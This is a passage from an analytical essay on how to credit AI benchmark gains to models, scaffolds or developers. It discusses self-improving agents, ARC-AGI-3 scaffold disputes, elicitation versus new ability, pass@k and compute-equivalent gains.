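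*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the grading benchmark, provides the other result, a score of 47.3% for o4-mini on the full benchmark. The comparison is inexact because o4-mini used a high reasoning setting and saw only the problem and the proposed solution, without the reference solution or guidelines. The tasks in the *Hyperagents* test set also seem easier than the full benchmark, since ProofAutoGrader scores 0.670 on the test set and 0.561 on the full benchmark. Adding this 11-point difference to 47.3% suggests that a plain, valid call might score about 0.58 on the test set.

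If this rough guess is right, the gain from a fair starting point would be about 0.05 instead of 0.63. With 100 test tasks, the standard error of one score is also about 0.05, so that gain would be hard to detect. Most of the headline figure may therefore measure how reliably a meta agent gets a capable model to answer in the right form.

The objection is a reason to count the gain as smaller, but it does not explain why the transferred meta agents did better than the starting ones. All of them used the same model, faced the same formatting problem and had 50 attempts. The transferred agents solved the problem every time, while the starting agents made almost no progress.

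The most likely reason is that the meta agents' prompts contained different information. The starting prompt includes neither a goal nor any test results. *Hyperagents* shows evolved versions that collect earlier results, calculate a success rate and add it to the prompt along with a request to find weaknesses. A prompt showing that every answer has failed gives a model good reason to check the format rather than add a new feature, as it might if told only to modify something.

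Another possibility is that the transferred code included a solution to the formatting problem. Some hyperagents had built libraries of prompt templates that already asked for answers in a structured format. The researchers separated the two parts by removing code changes to one or the other, but they don't say which part shared files belonged to.

A better experiment would start every run from a task agent that already returns valid grades. It would also tell the starting meta agent, in one added sentence of its prompt, what the goal is and where the results are. If the transferred meta agents still did much better, they would have learned something about improvement that a short instruction cannot supply.

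### The advantage after 200 iterations

The researchers also ran the full system on mathematics for 200 iterations, allowing the meta agent to change. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), and those that started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720). The difference was not significant. Transfer apparently helped mainly by making improvement faster, since the hyperagents that started from scratch eventually did almost as well.

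Even the reduction in time depends on whether earlier training is counted. The transferred hyperagents came from runs of 100 iterations, so with the 50 on mathematics they took up to 150 iterations to reach 0.630. The inexperienced ones took at most 200 to reach 0.610. The reduction is modest for one new domain, but it would be large if the same meta agent could go on to ten more without repeating its early training.

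Both groups may have been close to the limit of what o4-mini can do with better prompts. The researchers tested this by starting from ProofAutoGrader and a transferred meta agent. After 200 iterations, the best grader scored 0.700, a gain of three correct labels out of 100. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, but the average error in marks fell only from 0.178 to 0.175. The full benchmark includes the 200 tasks that guided the search, so this result is not entirely held out.

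This comparison avoids the formatting problem because ProofAutoGrader's answers were valid from the start. It is good evidence that the system can improve a competent agent a little. But part of the improvement seems specific to the benchmark. The new prompt includes the share of solutions to expect in each category, such as only about 6% being "almost" correct. It also lists mistakes that earlier versions made during development. The expected shares could make the grader worse on a set of solutions with different proportions.

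### Is good record-keeping a general capacity?

*Hyperagents* attributes the transfer mainly to two tools that appeared during the runs on papers and robots without anyone asking for them. One is a performance tracker, which saves every version's score and compares the average for the latest versions with that for earlier ones. The other is persistent memory, a file of notes that later versions read.

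The notes contain diagnoses and proposals as well as scores. According to one note, version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced at 61%. The note includes a proposal to combine the two. According to a later note, version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy dropped to 52% because of an overcorrection in the previous version. The next version went back to stricter criteria.

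Some hyperagents also began to check for one-sided predictions, or to plan bold changes early in a run and cautious ones near the end. The researchers found these habits by reading the code and notes. Their experiment shows that the meta agent as a whole matters, but doesn't measure how much each tool contributed.

This could reasonably be called a general capacity. Comparing results, finding out what went wrong and keeping the changes that worked doesn't depend on whether the subject is papers, robots or mathematics, which is why scientists in every field keep records. A claim of general intelligence also requires the ability to notice one's own mistakes, and here that ability appears to have helped in a domain that played no part in its development.

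One reply is that the usefulness of notes depends on the reader's ability and knowledge of the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the diagnoses in the notes, and it could presumably have made them before the run if someone had shown it the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the memory file a capability contortion, a workaround for missing memory.

The domains are also more alike than their subjects suggest. In each one, the meta agent edits Python files in the same loop, reads results from similar logs and tries to raise a score. Paper review and mathematics grading are especially close in form, and the starting agents in both failed on format. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed transfer to identical elements, and these domains share many. A stricter test would use a target with a different kind of feedback, such as one where results arrive only after weeks or no single score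 defines success.

Record-keeping seems to be a general method whose value depends on the user's ability. It can help wherever an agent gets repeated, scored attempts, which includes a great deal of useful work. But people learn many things from sparse or ambiguous feedback, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about learning under those conditions.

### Tests by other groups

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, tested Hyperagents and two other self-improvement methods on six games. They sorted the games by whether they mainly require exploring, planning or reasoning, and measured progress as the share of a gap that an agent closed:

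share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (reference score − score before)

Practice on one game sometimes helped a lot with another. A Hyperagents system developed on the game Combat raised its score on the game Farm from 1.048 to 1.191, slightly more than the 1.179 it reached by practising on Farm itself. Between games in different categories, scores rose in five of the eight directions tested. Three of those transferred agents also beat agents developed on the target game, although this was not always difficult, since direct practice on Hero had lowered the score from 0.100 to 0.085.

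These are tests of skill, because the agents played the new games without further development. The results on the ability to improve were less encouraging. Hyperagents was free to edit its whole codebase, but none of the 345 changes it retained across the six games altered the part that makes improvements. This seems to conflict with *Hyperagents*, in which the meta agents did evolve. The conflict may come partly from how the changes were classified, since Xu and colleagues had a model sort them, and stored notes could count as memory instead of as part of the improver.

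A further experiment on Combat applied the method to an existing scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly allowed it to change its improver. The scaffold scored 0.751 alone, 1.207 with a fixed improver and 1.326 with an editable one, so the fixed improver achieved about four fifths of the editable one's gain. The editable version may be better, but this is only one game, and the scores have no uncertainty intervals. Changing the model also made a larger difference than making the improver editable, since the editable version scored only 0.941 with Claude Opus 5.5.

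The fixed improver's success also makes the baseline in *Hyperagents* look unusually weak. The fixed starting meta agent in that paper achieved almost nothing in mathematics, whereas a fixed improver here raised the score by 61%. The tasks and models differ, but we would expect this gap if the starting meta agent mainly lacked adequate instructions.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) compares how models improve under the same conditions. Each agent keeps its weights frozen and learns only through notes and other files it creates. The researchers then test it on new tasks, including harder ones, and measure how efficiently it gained ability. Leading models differed sharply in how they improved. Skill at self-improvement therefore depends heavily on the frozen model, even when an agent changes only things outside it.

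## Crediting the model, the scaffold or the developers

A benchmark score belongs to a whole system, but a claim of general intelligence is usually about one part of it. People say that a model has become more general when what they observed was a model inside a scaffold that somebody wrote. Four candidates could deserve the credit, and each implies something different about other conditions:

| Candidate | What it covers | What should happen if it earned the score |
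|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained weights | The model also does well with other scaffolds |
| The scaffold | The code, prompts, tools and memory | Other models improve when they use it |
| The developers | Knowledge of the tasks that people wrote into the scaffold | The gain shrinks on tasks they did not foresee |
| The combination | A fit between one model and one scaffold | The gain disappears when either is replaced |

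Developers also influence the model itself by choosing what to train it on. Anthropic did not explain why Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record in July 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. This kind of preparation changes the model's weights, so a rule about scaffolds can't exclude it.

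### Why ARC Prize restricts scaffolds

The most detailed public dispute about credit concerns ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games without instructions. Its official leaderboard excludes scaffolds that people designed for the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation's reason is that developers can raise a score by writing enough instructions into a scaffold, or just by choosing the right tools, without making the system better at anything else. The score would then measure the designers' intelligence. At the launch, according to The Decoder, François Chollet argued that ordinary people can play these games without instructions or tools, so a true AGI should not need hand-written help either.

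Scores on ARC Prize's separate leaderboard for such scaffolds, the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, show how much a scaffold can affect results. The foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness", into which it built as much human intelligence as it could, scored 95.3% on the 25 public games. OpenClaw, an existing agent that the foundation adapted to the games and gave memory and code tools, scored 5.2%.

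According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. One scaffold, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but 0% on another called BP35. Without it, the model scored 0% on both. The foundation concluded that the format of the games was not holding the model back, and that a scaffold's gains on games its designers have seen do not carry over to games they haven't.

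TR87 is not among the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* names as the basis for the scaffolds, although The Decoder calls it a known game and BP35 an unfamiliar one. If the Duke team had not seen TR87, the 97.1% on it was a success on a new game, and the two results together show only that the scaffold helped more on one game than on the other.

The community leaderboard also suggests that some of the gain carried over to other games. The Duke team's agent scored 50.2% there on the 25 public games. Even if it scored 100% on the three known games, it must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. This inference assumes that the listed run used the scaffold from the foundation's test.

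The foundation's principle holds despite the weakness in its evidence, because a scaffold that works on new games of the same kind can still contain people's knowledge of that kind of game. Retrodict, a community entry that scored 99.9% on the public games, makes the agent check each guess about the rules against the recorded history before making a move. This is good scientific practice and would help in many other settings, but a person supplied it to the agent, whereas the human players had to think of it themselves.

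The foundation expects the best of these ideas to move into the models. For example, researchers first added written-out reasoning to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into o1. After such a move, the model gets the credit for a method that was once part of the scaffold.

### Reasoning that disappeared after every move

OpenAI objected that the official setup was itself a scaffold, and a bad one for its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8%. The model thinks in private messages before it acts, and the official setup discarded these after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

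The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of a game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 pictures of the model's past play.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private messages, and compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. The two scores don't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI changed both together.

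The 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% are not directly comparable, because the first comes from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones. It is also unclear which score this difference favors. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public ones as harder than the semi-private ones.

Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He called the use of different settings for different companies "a potential parity issue", but finds it acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

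When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways on the semi-private games. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize reports these scores for different amounts of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
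|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two figures people usually compare, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the difference is 35.9 points, and the higher-scoring run also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

Oddly, under the standard scaffold, the model did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the difference may partly be chance. A model with no private reasoning may also reason in its visible reply, which the standard scaffold keeps. That would support OpenAI's complaint, because a small amount of private reasoning would then lower the score.

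### Whether any scaffold can be neutral

The main argument for the standard scaffold is that it gives every model the same simple interface. If each company chose its own settings, nobody could tell whether one model beat another because it learned games better or because its company had better software for managing long conversations. Researchers can also read the notes a model keeps in the standard scaffold, whereas the adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

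OpenAI counters that the same interface doesn't suit every model equally. The company trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and offers them to customers that way. Removing that reasoning puts a model in a situation it wasn't trained for, while a model that naturally writes its plans into its replies loses much less.

The comparison with people favours OpenAI on this point, because ARC Prize's policy is to test machines and people the same way as far as possible, and human players remember what they were thinking one move earlier. However, a person's memory is part of the person, while retained reasoning and compaction depend on software around the weights. Someone who wants to know what the weights can do with minimal support has reason to prefer the lower score, while a customer deciding whether to use the product would care more about the higher one.

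The lower score also measures skill at choosing what to write down. The official prompt at launch included the line "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", but it did not mention that the model's private reasoning would be lost. A sufficiently adaptable system could detect the repeated loss and put more in its replies, though it is not obvious that the games were meant to test this.

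So no scaffold suits every model equally well. But scaffolds also differ widely in how much they contain about the task, and this matters more for crediting the developers. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no facts about the games, so game knowledge that people wrote into the scaffold can't explain the 99.9%, although knowledge from training still could. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* likewise reports a near-perfect score with a scaffold that developers use for ordinary commercial work.

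The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the scaffold's role in its title. The choice of scaffold made a large difference to the score, but a scaffold that only preserves and condenses a model's thoughts cannot supply them. Even without this help, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 had in July.

The foundation decided to publish and label both scores from then on because they measure different things. The standard scaffold compares models under one minimal interface, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its own company designed. ARC Prize's summary table, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% in November 2026, close to GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6's score in the table matches its adapter result, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score also depended on an adapter.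 These figures are therefore best read as scores for a model together with its context management.

### When the agent writes its own scaffold

The objection that people did the work is weaker if the agent builds its own tools after the game begins. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a scaffold that a frozen model can edit while it plays. The model can change its prompt, store facts and guesses in memory, save Python routines, and create helper agents. A separate model call, the "Refiner", periodically rereads the record of play and revises all four without restarting the game.

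With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public games at a cost of $774. With Hermes, another scaffold that can save routines, the same model scored 8.25% at a cost of $5,674. Hermes completed more levels, 70 against 64, but it averaged 15.3 times the human baseline's actions per completed level, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness. Under the benchmark's squared scoring, a level completed at Hermes's average earns 0.4%, and one at Continual Harness's average earns 46%.

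The stopping rules partly explain the difference in the number of actions. Continual Harness had to stop a game once it used more than five times the human number of actions on a level, whereas Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions. The rules do not explain the difference in scores, because levels completed that slowly earn almost no points.

Karten attributes much of the advantage to reuse. Saved routines produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes also often wrote useful programs, such as one that searched for a route, but usually discarded them after one use. Only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) saved a routine or a memory. These counts make the explanation plausible, though running Continual Harness without the ability to save routines would test it directly.

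People still designed the framework the agent worked in. For ARC-AGI-3, they changed when the model receives a fresh prompt, added a confidence rating to each memory, and made the Refiner run whenever the agent completed a level or lost. The last change uses knowledge of the benchmark's format, so Chollet's distinction would probably rule it out. But it contains nothing about the rules of any particular game. The agent had to discover those and write the routines itself.

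GPT-6 Astra went further in PRO-LONG, the setup in which it wrote its own programs for each game. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together.

Tools that a model writes during play are good evidence that developers did not put the solution into the scaffold, but much weaker evidence that the system gained an ability. A model that writes a route-finding program halfway through a game could presumably have written one before it started. During play, it learned that this game needed one, and saving the program meant it did not have to write it again.

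### Crossing models with scaffolds

To separate the contributions of the model, the scaffold and the developers, researchers can run several models with each of several scaffolds on the same tasks. They also need to divide the tasks at random before anyone builds a scaffold. The scaffold designers may study one half, the known tasks, but must never see the other half, the new tasks. Without random division, the new tasks might simply be harder.

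The smallest version has two models and two scaffolds. In this invented example, one scaffold is minimal and the other adds memory:

| | New tasks, minimal | New tasks, memory | Known tasks, minimal | Known tasks, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 30% | 70% | 30% | 90% |

On the new tasks, memory adds 10 points for model A and 40 for model B. The difference between these gains is called the interaction:

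interaction = (70 − 30) − (20 − 10) = 30 points

Suppose a company moves from model A with the minimal scaffold to model B with a scaffold that has memory, and its score rises from 10% to 70%. If it changes the model first, the model appears to add 20 points and the scaffold 40. If it changes the scaffold first, the scaffold appears to add 10 and the model 50. Neither account is wrong, because the scaffold adds 10 points by itself, the model adds 20 by itself, and the remaining 30 appear only when the two are combined. Dividing those 30 points equally would credit the model with 35 and the scaffold with 25, but an equal split is only a convention and doesn't show which part is more intelligent.

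On the known tasks, which the developers had seen, memory adds 40 points for model A and 60 for model B. These gains are 30 and 20 points larger than on the new tasks, and the differences are the best estimate of how much seeing the tasks helped the developers. A company that published only the known-task scores would make the scaffold look four times as useful to model A as it is on new tasks.

A scaffold that helps every model on new tasks probably supplies something they all lacked, such as a way to retrieve old observations. The scaffold deserves credit for that, and researchers can still use it to compare models. But if it brings all the models up to nearly the same high score, the scaffold may account for most of that score. The foundation's program that replays human moves is an extreme example, because it would solve every public game with any model attached. Researchers can easily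 check for this by running the scaffold with a very weak model.

If a scaffold helps only one model, the likely reason is either that it matches the way that model was trained, as OpenAI says of retained reasoning, or that only that model is strong enough to use it. Karten reports that Continual Harness works best with strong models. Testing an equally strong model from another company would help separate these explanations, because that model should also benefit if strength is what matters. Scaffolds also commonly help some models more than others. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet about four times as much as o3-mini.

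GPT-6 Astra has scores at low and maximum effort with both the standard scaffold and the adapter, which form a full two-by-two table with effort settings in place of models. Going from low to maximum effort added 45.2 points with the standard scaffold but only 0.6 with the adapter, an interaction of −44.6 points. The gain with the adapter may be small because preserved reasoning makes long thinking before each move unnecessary, or because a score of 98% leaves almost no room to rise. Only tests on harder games could distinguish these explanations.

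Measuring an interaction also takes many tasks, because it combines the random error of four scores. If each combination attempts its own 60 tasks and solves about half of them, the standard error of the interaction is about 13 points. The 30-point interaction in the example would then be a little more than two standard errors from zero. Giving all four combinations the same tasks usually reduces the error.

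When a model writes its own scaffold, researchers have to decide what to hold fixed. They can start several models from the same unedited frame and let each build its own tools, which tests how well the models build and use them. Or they can give one model's finished prompt, memories and routines to another. If a weaker model then clears new levels efficiently with Gemini's saved routines, much of the value lies in what Gemini wrote. If it fails, the value depended on a model that could use the routines at the right time.

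## Drawing out existing ability versus adding new ability

A new scaffold can raise a score without giving the agent any ability it lacked. The first mathematics grader in *Hyperagents* scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, and its model could probably already grade quite well. Researchers call it elicitation when better prompts, tools or sampling get a model to show ability it already has. A simple argument implies that all of a self-improving agent's gains are elicitation, however far they transfer.

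### The frozen-model argument

The argument has four steps:

1. In most self-improving agents, the model's weights never change.
2. Those weights, given suitable prompts and tools, produce whatever the agent does on a new task.
3. So a gain shows ability that the model already had.
4. So transfer to a new domain shows how broad the model's pretraining was, and not that the agent has gained a general capacity.

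The first step is mostly correct. *SIA* (2026) describes an exception, a system that updates both its scaffold and its model's weights. Whether the training added ability to systems like that is a separate dispute.

The second step is false as it stands, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its code, and sometimes only on its code. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for a better scaffold for a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. On tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away, the score rose from 0% to 100%. The winning scaffold was a 503-line program that never called the model. It used fixed procedures for heating, cooling and cleaning, and a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found.

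A defender of the argument can reply that a model still wrote the program. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes, and its weights were frozen too. This is a good reply, but it requires "the model" in the argument to include every model that helped build the agent. A small model's score can then rise because a large model did work for it in advance.

Memory and tools can also extend what a system can do while the model is in use. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent that doesn't know the director and may search only once cannot look up the answer, however often it tries, because it has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. A scaffold that allows two searches lets it do both. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026)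 goes further, arguing that because scaffolds are ordinary computer programs, only the theoretical limits of computation bound what an agent could in principle build.

That is true but matters little, because it doesn't establish which programs a frozen model will actually write. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) used three search methods to look for better bounds on nine mathematical problems. On one problem, all three methods stopped at 0.3521 because none could get past a limit set by how people had formulated it. After the researchers reformulated the problem by hand, all three reached 0.3482, which is a better bound.

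There is also evidence that a model's weights matter a great deal even when the improvement comes from its scaffold. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) separates a model's skill at writing scaffold updates from its ability to benefit from them. Updates written by the small Qwen3.5-9B helped about as much as those written by Claude Opus 4.6. But weak models gained little from any updates, because they failed to use the new tools and notes or didn't follow them faithfully. The gains therefore probably depend on ability the model already had.

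### Information from the target task

The third step leaves out what an agent learns from its scores. Suppose an agent has to open a lock with a random four-digit code. No model has the code in its weights, but an agent that tries combinations and records the failures will open the lock within 10,000 attempts, and can open it immediately the next time. The agent got this information from the lock, and it can get information from benchmark results in the same way. For example, a self-improving grader can store the share of solutions that usually deserve full marks.

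*BOXBOX* (2026) shows how much feedback from the task itself can help. Its agents spent four hours making programs run faster. They achieved a speedup of 1.44 times with a fixed scaffold and 1.28 times with a scaffold optimised in advance. Agents that revised their scaffold while working on the task reached 1.70 times, and the average model cost per run fell from $23.22 to $16.43.

The defender can answer that such an agent picks up facts about one task, and that the model already had the ability to learn from results. This seems right for lock codes and answer frequencies. But if the reply covers everything an agent could learn, it also implies that a person who spends two years learning French could speak it before starting, because their brain was able to learn it. Being able to do something is different from being able to learn it, and the third step equates the two.

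Some agents learn less from experience than their scores suggest. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports experiments that altered agents' stored experience. The agents relied on raw records of past attempts but often ignored or misread condensed summaries, partly because their pretraining was enough for some tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) retested two methods that store lessons as text. When the tasks were shuffled, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. Task order can affect real learning too, but a gain that depends so heavily on it is poor evidence of a lasting new ability.

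### Broad latent ability

The fourth step contrasts broad pretraining with a general capacity, but a model with enough latent ability might already be generally intelligent. If a frozen model can grade proofs, judge papers and design rewards for robots once someone sets it up properly, it does well on any definition of general intelligence based on breadth. The transfer result is then evidence about the model, and the self-improvement process only revealed what the model could already do.

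The defender can accept this, because they denied only that self-improvement added anything. They can also question how strongly the breadth supports a claim of general intelligence. Chollet's measure discounts whatever pretraining supplied, and a model might have acquired its skills separately, like the company with ten thousand programs. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that many tests of self-improving agents use familiar settings whose rules pretraining may already cover, so these tests barely measure learning.

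The frozen-model argument therefore does not prove that self-improvement never adds ability, but it is a good reason to check, in each case, what the unchanged model could already do.

### When a model "already had" an ability

The answer depends on how much help the unchanged model gets. A workable definition names a budget: the model already had an ability if it succeeds within that budget, given clear instructions and a valid answer format. Suppose an improved agent now reliably solves a task. Whether this is a new ability varies as follows:

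| Record of the unchanged model | Budget of one attempt | Budget of 1,000 attempts | Budget of light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 2% of attempts | Almost always counts as new | Already had | Already had |
| Fails 1,000 times, but succeeds after fine-tuning on 200 similar tasks | New | New | Already had |
| Fails even after fine-tuning | New | New | New |

For budgets of many attempts, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they make a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

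pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If a model makes 100 attempts and 2 are correct, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. Allowing fifty attempts instead of one would therefore change a person's conclusion from "the model can't do the task" to "it probably can."

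When k is large, pass@k can give credit for guessing. A grader that picks one of four labels at random has a 99% chance of including the right one in 16 attempts, so pass@k is useless for the mathematics grading in *Hyperagents*. It works much better for programs, which rarely pass a thorough set of tests by luck. When nothing can check the attempts, a majority vote is a fairer use of the same budget, because a user would otherwise not know which attempt to trust.

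It is also hard to show that a model can't do a task. A model that solves a task in 2% of attempts has a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so the tasks "never solved in 64 attempts" include some that the model can do.

Fine-tuning gives a model the most help of any method for drawing out an ability, but its results are the hardest to interpret because the examples may teach the ability they are supposed to reveal. Fine-tuning on examples that share the target task's format but not its content would reduce this problem.

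Allowing many attempts can also make an important improvement look trivial. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If a better scaffold raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Someone could call this gain pure elicitation, because the model could already do every step. But no realistic number of attempts would have finished the task before, so for long tasks, making existing skills reliable can amount to adding a new ability.

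### The same dispute over trained weights

Changing the weights does not settle the matter, because training may also do no more than make existing ability reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained ones caught up and usually overtook them. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems:

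| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the model's measured ability with one attempt per problem but slightly reduced it with the larger budget. Yue and colleagues also checked whether the untrained model had just guessed well. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. On a set of 30 competition problems, another trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23 its untrained version solved.

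Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. This makes sense because the solutions contain reasoning from outside the model. The ALFWorld program similarly gave a weaker agent a stronger model's knowledge through code.

Several later studies support their conclusion. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, the questions models no longer solved in any sample outnumbered those they solved for the first time. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected problems that base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning brought only modest progress on these, while some distilled models did much better. In a small test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's score by 2.1 points with one attempt and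 by about 4.8 points with 4 to 16 attempts, but lowered it with 64.

Other researchers report that training does add new ability. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the 2025 paper ProRL argued that sufficiently long training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model had not solved even with extensive sampling. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information and found that its best score in two attempts beat the untrained model's best in 16. This is a large gain in efficiency, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the untrained model would never catch up. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, catching up often took tens or hundreds of attempts.

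Zhai and colleagues tested search agents with up to 64 attempts and five rounds of searching. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions, adjusting only a small set of added weights, and counted which test questions it could answer at least once:

| Type of question (100 each) | Before | After | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
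| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities on tasks with dependent searches, but the numbers are small for that claim. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Their analysis also found that training mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already used, though this is what one would expect if more reliable steps make longer tasks possible.

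As of 2026, much of the disagreement seems to come from studies starting with different models. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and programming more heavily than that, which would explain the results of Yue and colleagues. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the order of training also matters, because reinforcement learning raised scores with both 1 and 32 attempts when it came before the model had seen worked solutions to the same questions.

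*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that we can't tell whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or draws out existing ability without knowing what the base model can do. In experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step of a solution reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. A modest number of examples of combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to work. The evidence supports the view that reinforcement learning can add ability by these tests, but that on familiar tasks it mostly makes existing successes more frequent.

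### Gains measured as training compute

Whether a technique draws out existing ability or adds new ability, one can compare its gain with the gain from training a bigger model. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) does this using the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Suppose ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a scaffold raises it to 47%. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the scaffold is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five.

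Davidson and colleagues reviewed prompting methods, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing between answers, and generated training data. Most of the techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. These figures are now out of date because developers have since trained many of the same behaviors into their models.

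A recent paper, *Mendel Gödel Machine*, compares model sizes instead. It reports that its scaffold raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score above GPT-5's on the Polyglot exercises, although GPT-5 has an estimated 117 times as many parameters. That ratio is not a compute-equivalent gain, and the comparison is uneven because Qwen was scored on 60 exercises used to develop the scaffold, while GPT-5 was scored on all 225 with a different scaffold.

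A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the benchmark that produced it. The ALFWorld program took a tiny model from 0% to 100%. Achieving the same improvement through training could take vastly more compute, but the gain wouldn't show that the model had become more capable in general. The measure also can't distinguish drawing out existing ability from adding new ability, because it captures only the size of the gain.

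### Controls for a claim of new ability

Ding and colleagues offer a method for separating the sources of a gain. They run the original scaffold with as much computing power as the new one uses, for example by taking a majority vote over several attempts. They also make a copy of the new scaffold without any shortcuts that exploit the benchmark. Then:

- extra computing = original scaffold with equal compute − original scaffold
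- overfitting = new scaffold − new scaffold without shortcuts
- remainder = new scaffold without shortcuts − original scaffold with equal compute

Suppose a scaffold raises a system's score from 40% to 70%. The original system reaches 48% when given the same compute as the scaffolded one, and the scaffolded system reaches only 58% without its shortcuts. Of the 30-point gain, 8 points come from extra compute and 12 from overfitting, which leaves 10 that might be a real improvement.

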